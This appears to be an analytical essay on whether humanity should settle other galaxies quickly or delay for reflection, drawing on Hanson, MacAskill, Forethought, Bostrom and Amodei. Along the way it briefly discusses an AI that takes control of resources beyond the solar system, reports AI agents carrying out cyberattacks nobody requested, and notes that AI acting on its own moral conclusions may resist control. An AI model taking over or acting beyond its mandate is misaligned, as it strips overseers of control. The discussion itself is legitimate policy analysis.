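If every settlement ran the same program on the same stored records of the people alive at launch, and the program contained no random steps, they would all get the same answer even if they were isolated from one another. But nothing the settlers learned would affect the answer, and the launchers could have run the program once at home and sent the result. The only reasons to leave first would be that the calculation takes a long time or that staying is dangerous.

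A procedure that takes new experience into account can lead to different answers in different places. Yudkowsky leaves open whether different starting versions would converge on one result or settle into several stable ones. He thinks even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect humanity's eventual course. Separate settlements would begin in different surroundings and go through ten thousand years or more of such accidents.

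They might also disagree about whose wishes to count. Arbital recommends counting everyone alive today. A commenter on the page replies that people could as easily argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or any creature whose wishes an AI could work out, or for giving more weight to those with more influence. Two settlements that chose differently could reach opposite conclusions without either one reasoning badly. If a settlement counts its current inhabitants, a million founders could create a majority by making ten million digital minds designed to approve of whatever the founders were doing. The new minds would have 91% of the votes.

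Yudkowsky calls the move from a collective procedure to separate individual ones a "one-way hatch", because people who decide together can later choose to decide separately, but would then have no common procedure for choosing to reunite. He was writing about individuals, but the argument is even stronger for settlements in galaxies that can't exchange messages, where giving each settlement its own procedure would be irreversible.

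Disagreement between settlements needn't make the future worse on average. In the earlier example of two plans, reflection leads to the right one 70% of the time, and a galaxy is worth 100 under the right plan and 10 under the wrong one. If all the settlements follow a single decision, there is a 30% chance that every galaxy follows the wrong plan. If they decide independently, almost certainly about 30% of galaxies will follow it. The expected value is 73 per galaxy either way, but independent decisions avoid the risk of losing nearly everything.

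### What settlements could add

By comparing their conclusions, settlements could do better than any of them would alone. Suppose eleven settlements each have an independent 70% chance of picking the right plan, and all adopt the majority's choice. The majority will be right about 92% of the time, raising the expected value from 73 to 93. This gain disappears if the settlements all make the same mistake. A civilization that wants to learn from its settlements therefore has to let them reason differently, which makes it more likely that they will never agree.

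More settlements would also add more minds working on the question and more ways of life to observe. But most of these benefits don't require settling other galaxies. Eleven communities inside the solar system could reflect separately and compare results within hours. Distant settlements would add experience of life on the scale of a galaxy, but only settlers near enough to receive reports in time could learn from it.

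The more distinctive benefit is that no central authority could stop the debate everywhere. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson imagines a strong world government that has learned to manage competition, overpopulation and changing values. He argues that it would see independent colonies as a threat to this control and would want to ban or tightly restrict them. Someone who expects such a government to end free debate has a reason to send settlers out of its reach. If each of a thousand settlements had an independent 10% chance of permanent dictatorship, about 900 would stay free, whereas a civilization with a single government would have a 10% chance of losing its freedom everywhere. But distance would also protect the other 100 or so dictatorships from outside intervention.

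Settlers might ignore what they learned if they stood to lose by acting on it. A settlement built on the labour of digital minds would have owners, laws and perhaps an economy that depended on treating those minds as if they didn't matter. Arbital considers a hypothetical case in which 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would allow the ownership of artificial people as long as they were among the owners. As a safeguard, it suggests letting the project's sponsors, also after ideal reflection, approve or reject the result but not rewrite it. A fleet could carry a similar check based on records of the people who launched it. They wouldn't have profited from the settlement's mistakes, but they might have shared the settlers' prejudices.

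The launch model, in which launching now is worth 64 and waiting is worth 73 before any risk, shows how much these obstacles matter. Let $f$ be the share of a settlement's value that is already committed before reflection finishes, and $s$ the chance that settlers switch plans when reflection tells them to. If they build and reflect at the same time, the result is worth

$$64+9\,s\,(1-f)$$

Reflecting while expanding is never worse than launching with a plan that nobody can change, as long as reflection doesn't corrupt good values. Waiting at home is worth $73(1-c)$, where $c$ is the chance of a catastrophe during the wait. If the catastrophe couldn't reach the settlements, reflecting while expanding would be better than waiting whenever $c$ was above the figure in the last column.

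| Chance settlers switch | Share already committed | Worth of building while reflecting | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 72.0 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 68.1 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 64.5 | 11.7% |

So a small danger at home is enough to justify leaving if settlers are open-minded and build slowly, but if they build fast and resist change, reflecting on the way hardly improves on the original plan.

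### Selection for settlers who hurry

Even if most settlers were open-minded, the ones who spread fastest might not be. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists who launch "seeds" towards star systems, build up resources where they land, and launch more. It assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed systems, so whoever lands in one first keeps it.

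Let $G$ be the expected number of a colony's seeds that land successfully at a distance $x$ after a time $T$. If colonists at the front could keep pace with it while $G=2$, some of them could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or aiming a little farther, though they would leave slightly fewer successors. Their descendants would become the new front, and this would repeat until the front moved at the highest $x/T$ for which $G$ is at least 1. Each colony there would launch many seeds, of which on average only one would survive to found another colony, and a colony that used any resources for other goals would fall behind.

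Suppose each hop covers 100 light-years and takes 300 years, including 100 years of building. A group that added three years of moral debate at each stop would be 3,000 years behind its rivals after crossing 100,000 light-years. The rivals would by then be 1,000 light-years ahead and would have taken every system they wanted on the way.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns through the most easily used resources in the cosmos and leaves the rest mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values should still hurry to catch up, so few would stay to build lasting civilizations.

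However, settlers can send their probes onward first and hold the debate afterwards. The probes need only carry an instruction to reflect later, which adds almost nothing to their weight. If it made a probe a trillionth slower, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The limit on how far anyone can travel also helps, because once all the reachable galaxies have owners, nobody gains by burning more resources to go faster. This works only if the instruction survives every generation of copying and the settlers still want to follow it when the race is over.

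Selection also needs many generations of colonists. Armstrong and Sandberg's fleet would fly directly from the Sun to each galaxy, so faster settlers would have no generations between galaxies in which to take over. Selection could still occur among the stars of a single galaxy, unless the founding probe enforced rules on all its descendants. Hanson leaves property rights and coordination among colonies to later research, and both could change his result. His model is a good reason not to let many independent groups leave without rules, but a weaker objection to one coordinated launch.

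### Mistakes that can and can't be repaired

Ongoing reflection is most useful for mistakes that settlers can still correct when they discover them.

| Mistake | What later reflection could change | What would stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust laws or government | The laws, if rulers allow it | The harm already done |
| Wasteful use of energy | How settlers use what is left | The energy already spent |
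| Making digital minds that suffer | Their treatment from then on | All the suffering so far |
| Destroying native life | How settlers treat life elsewhere | That life and its descendants |
| Creating a vast population of the wrong kind of minds | Which minds settlers create next | Perhaps the whole galaxy |
| Removing people's ability to doubt | Perhaps nothing | The chance to correct anything else |

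The faster a settlement builds, the more it loses during a period of waste. Ten thousand years of complete waste would lose one part in 100,000 of a settlement's resources if it used them evenly over a billion years, but 1% if it used them evenly over a million. Building slowly at first would therefore allow many errors to be corrected with little loss.

Suffering doesn't become small in this way. If a trillion digital servants suffered for those ten thousand years, that would add up to ten quadrillion years of suffering. People who think later happiness can make up for this may still call it a tiny part of a good billion-year future, but others will think the settlers should have worked out which minds can suffer before making any. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a chance of about 70% that space settlement by humans or their successors would cause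 more suffering than it reduces. This estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't count happiness, but anyone who accepts it and gives priority to preventing suffering should be wary of building now and reflecting later.

Settlers who create the wrong population could physically undo the mistake but might have no right to. Suppose they fill a galaxy with simple, contented minds and then conclude that richer lives would have been far better. To make room for those lives, they would have to kill or dispossess beings who are happy and want to go on living. If those beings never age, the mistake could last until the galaxy's energy runs out.

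Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea of sending monitors with the settlers. The monitors would forbid some of the worst irreparable acts from the start and otherwise leave the colonies free to govern themselves. Every probe would carry a superintelligent enforcer that stayed more powerful than anyone in the colony. It would stop the colony from seizing others' territory, racing wastefully to claim more, running experiments that could destroy the universe, or causing suffering on a vast scale. Any new probe the colony sent out would have to carry a copy of the enforcer.

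Legitimate authorities could update the enforcers' rules, for example after a vote by everyone. But by Olson's formula, if expansion ran at 99% of light speed, only settlements in the innermost 3.8% of the final volume could send votes home and learn the result. Forethought also suggests that the enforcers might switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted out of each other's reach. Disasters could then no longer spread between galaxies, but nothing would prevent suffering within one.

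Forethought admits that the enforcers would themselves be a form of lock-in, and suggests that people might delay launch until they had chosen the rules after careful reflection. It would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the enforcers would follow those rules. Before the first probe left, people would have to decide at least which digital minds can suffer, how much suffering is too much, and who may change these decisions.

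## What the choice means for AI decisions now

People alive today may have to decide whether to expand into space quickly or wait. If advanced AI speeds up technological progress enough, humanity could be ready to start expanding within decades, and it would do so with whatever aims and institutions it had at the time. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about whether anyone can usefully prepare for it now.

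### How soon a launch could become possible

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill makes the case for preparing. He thinks there may soon be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that other technology speeds up too. His example of growth that would alarm political leaders is an economy that doubles every six months.

Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's entire output. If it doubled every six months, that would take 22 years, compared with 3,100 years at 1% growth a year. After 12 years, humanity would have a millionth of the Sun's output, enough to launch a small probe toward each of 10 billion galaxies within months. Nobody knows whether industry can grow that fast. Most of the growth would have to happen in space, since a millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight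 that reaches Earth.

MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between people realising that wide settlement is coming and the settlement itself. He thinks the people who would negotiate the rules don't discuss them seriously, presumably because they consider very rapid expansion in the next 10 to 30 years almost impossible. A few people in AI do discuss it. According to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*, the OpenAI executive Josh Achiam led a conference session that covered the urgency of working out space governance before Elon Musk tries to colonize other planets. Avi Parrack has researched AI, space expansion and governance at Forethought, whose 2026 plan for an enforcer on every probe is an attempt to design such rules.

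The institutions that decide whether to expand into space might be very new. MacAskill points out that whoever builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has to decide whose orders it follows. The obvious choice is the project's governing board. If superintelligent labour soon made up nearly the whole economy, that board would decide what happened next in the world, including whether to hand power back. It would presumably decide on space launches too.

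The AI's own goals would matter more if people lost control of it. MacAskill imagines an AI that cares somewhat about humanity, takes over without violence and leaves people to run Earth while it controls the resources outside the solar system. The AI would then have nearly all of the affectable universe, and what it did there would depend on how its developers had trained it, probably years before anyone built a probe.

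### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The main law on expanding into space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. It forbids states to appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. States are also responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorize and supervise them. But every state is free to explore and use space, so the treaty doesn't prevent anyone from sending a probe to another star.

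It is much less clear when using a place amounts to appropriating it. Forethought notes that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States is very permissive about private extraction. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they mine from an asteroid, on the theory that taking the ore is different from claiming the asteroid. That distinction is reasonable for a mine that removes a few tonnes, but a self-replicating probe could turn the whole asteroid, and then the rest of the planetary system, into machinery without its owner claiming any of it.

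The treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", singling out the Moon even though the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more material. It provides no way to divide up star systems, and any state can leave with a year's notice. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, a country could withdraw, launch probes and keep whatever they reached.

### Proposals for keeping the decision open

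MacAskill presents his proposals as untested ideas and expects many to prove misguided or even harmful. The most direct proposal is to delay wide settlement and resource extraction. Countries could ban owning or using certain quantities of space resources, or require approval from several governments before anyone claims them. They could also start with non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration.

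MacAskill suggests that the restrictions might begin only once an intelligence explosion is under way, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments may accept such limits more readily because they would give up nothing today. The 1% trigger would also give some warning. If the space economy doubled every six months while Earth's stayed the same size, it would take a little over three years to grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to match it.

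A trigger based on the size of the space economy is better at preventing a resource grab than at preventing a launch. A single probe needs so little energy that a group able to make one might launch it while the space economy was still well below 1%, so a rule about launches would have to apply from the start.

For launches, MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties. The clause could make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, or it could allow only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. He thinks an advocate might get this adopted without much resistance. The scientific exception would need careful wording, because Barlow's survey probes explore the galaxy by copying themselves across it, and the factories that build them could also build for settlers.

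MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued for 19 years, because he believed the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent ones started five years later, and those took effect four years after that. Making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

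Twenty years could be a very long time during an intelligence explosion, so MacAskill raises the possibility of measuring a law's life in computation instead. For example, a law could expire once the world had done as much computation as it would in 20 years at the rate when the law passed. If the rate doubled every six months, the law would last about 2.4 years. Such a law would be less likely to outlive the conditions it was meant for, but legislators thinking at human speed would hardly have time to debate its renewal.

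For people who fear haste, temporary launch permits are safer than a temporary ban. If governments can't agree to renew a ban, anyone can make an irreversible launch the next day, whereas an expired permit returns everyone to waiting. But temporary permits make it easier to drift into the endless pause that worries Hanson.

MacAskill's broadest proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion itself, which would delay many decisions at once. A country that kept going could overtake those that slowed down, but he argues that its rivals would probably find out through spying and could then speed up too. Since countries would face this choice repeatedly, they might all do better to stay slow. Limits on power stations and chip production would be easier to check than limits on software. An agreement to leave space resources alone for a while would also lower the ceiling on industrial growth by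 a factor of about a billion, because the Sun gives off about that many times the energy Earth receives.

He adds that a leading country should be willing to share what it gains, since 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is convincing for ordinary wealth, which matters less the more one has. But a leader who values galaxies in proportion to their number would value the two offers equally, so the leaders who most want galaxies would have the least reason to share.

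### Leaving the problem to later decision-makers

A response on the EA Forum, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, questions whether people should write these rules now, since nobody really knows what the world will look like after AGI. A space treaty passed today could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later have helped people write a better one.

This objection is strong against a treaty that divides up the galaxies in advance, but weaker against a clause that only requires agreement before launch, because later decision-makers would still decide how to divide them. Even that clause wouldn't be neutral, because it would give a veto to whoever had to agree, and governments seldom give up a veto.

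Later decision-makers may also know the best rule and still not adopt it. MacAskill gives the example of voting. Most democracies use plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, although researchers have recommended better methods for decades. He knows of no major institution that has adopted much of this research, apart from some use of instant-runoff voting, which he says experts don't rate highly either. Changing the method would change who holds power, so the people who benefit from the old one resist. People who already held star systems would have at least as much reason to resist a fairer way of dividing them.

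Another objection is that today's rules may not bind anyone by then. A country with an overwhelming lead in AI could leave a treaty or ignore it. MacAskill hopes that public discussion now could at least give negotiators defaults to start from if they suddenly had to decide. That is plausible, but the benefit would be modest, and it would depend on countries still negotiating.

Nearer dangers may also deserve the effort more. In the launch model, a hurried launch is worth 64, so reducing the chance of a catastrophe before launch by one percentage point is worth about 0.64. A considered launch is worth 73, so a treaty clause would need about a 7% chance of turning a hurried launch into a considered one to be worth as much. Few people would claim that for a single clause, but getting it adopted might not take much labor. MacAskill thinks the community of space-governance experts is small enough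 for a handful of people to influence, whereas lowering the risk from AI by a percentage point could take thousands. On these numbers, it makes sense for a few specialists to work on launch rules now, but not for large numbers of AI safety researchers to switch to them.

Capable AI advisers could arguably still solve the problem when it arrives. MacAskill has high hopes for them and thinks they could help people see major challenges coming and avoid subtle mistakes, for example about the rights of digital minds. But he guesses that society will probably use their advice too little rather than too much, because people distrust AI and governments are slow to buy it.

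An AI could be excellent at engineering but poor at philosophy. Engineers can test whether an engine works, but nobody has verified answers to questions such as which minds can suffer or what galaxies should be used for, so developers have much less to train a model on in philosophy. MacAskill suggests collecting high-quality data for judging conceptual reasoning, which would hardly be worth doing if the skill came automatically with general ability.

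Commercial pressure could make this worse. MacAskill expects AI companies to want models that give predictable moral judgements, stick to the status quo and avoid controversy. A model trained that way might be useless for finding out that the status quo is badly wrong. AI could also produce sophisticated arguments for false claims, and people wouldn't know which systems to trust.

Bad advice could be worse than none. In the earlier example of two plans, a launch without reflection was worth 64, and reflection added value only if it was right more than 60% of the time. If people follow advisers who are right only half the time, the launch is worth 55 instead of 64.

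The order in which AI acquires skills also matters. If it learns to build probes before it learns to reason well about ethics, people will for a time be able to launch probes without being able to get good advice about whether they should. MacAskill suggests that donors could pay AI systems to research such large strategic questions, including philosophical ones, as soon as the systems are good enough.

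MacAskill would also rather have AI that tries to find out what is good than AI with a fixed list of values. An AI with a slightly wrong method of moral reasoning may correct it, while one with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them. But an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may be harder to keep under human control, and MacAskill accepts that this could be a major trade-off.

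### The argument over the pace of AI

AI companies and governments are already arguing about a much shorter delay to AI development. Their proposals raise some of the same questions about what waiting is for and how to make everyone wait.

In September, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to help build its successors, so its progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

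Amodei thinks earlier calls to slow AI development made little sense. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He believes there is now a great deal to learn, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The case for delaying a space launch also depends on there being something to learn during the delay.

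Bostrom also finds that the best time to pause is when researchers have the real system to study. One model in his 2026 paper assumes very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He concludes that, for people alive today, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before deploying it widely.

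Another of his models adds safety tests. Developers run a test each time their work has reduced the danger by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to deploy soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. A civilization with probes could use a similar rule instead of fixing a ten-thousand-year wait in advance. For example, it might launch once new objections to its plan became rare, though that would be a much weaker test than examining an actual machine.

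The proposals became more specific in November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

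OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a plan to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with the limit rising as safety measures and human abilities improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI would rely on agreement between companies, while Anthropic would rely on law. Such a limit might also restrict how far AI could compress ten thousand years of reflection into a few years, if that required minds far beyond human understanding.

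Some critics want much more. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. The ban would probably also delay launches to other galaxies, although Casar's concern is keeping AI under human control. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can build AI safely. He also wants to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone.

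People who want to launch early should also say whether they would accept a ban that bound everybody. If they would hurry only because rivals might launch first, they ought to welcome it. Anyone who would still reject it must think waiting is a mistake in itself, perhaps because of dangers on Earth or because they are confident in their values.

### Where the comparison fails

Delaying AI could harm people alive today far more than delaying space settlement. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he hopes superintelligent AI could help prevent many of those deaths. Almost nobody alive would notice a year's delay in launching probes to other galaxies. A person could therefore oppose any slowdown in AI and, without contradiction, favour waiting ten thousand years to settle the galaxies.

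Bostrom's waiting times also can't be used to estimate how long to delay a launch, because he counts only people who already exist, and almost everyone the launch decision affects doesn't exist yet.

Amodei also wants time for a different kind of learning. Researchers can study by experiment how AI systems behave and where they fail, but moral inquiry has no comparable experiments and may take far longer. On the learning curve used earlier, two more years of ordinary reflection would add only about 0.0025 to a launch worth 64. If the same two years reduced the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, they would add about 0.64, more than 250 times as much. So slowing AI by a year or two would help the launch decision mainly by making it more likely that people survive to make it.

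Bostrom warns that a pause on AI could backfire in several ways, and these warnings apply to space launches better than his numbers do. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. It could drive work into secret or military programmes, or require a system of control that makes the world more totalitarian. A pause meant to be brief could also become a permanent ban.

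He also warns that computer hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A ban on launches could have a similar effect. If industry in the solar system kept growing for ten thousand years, far more groups would be able to send probes when the ban ended than when it began.
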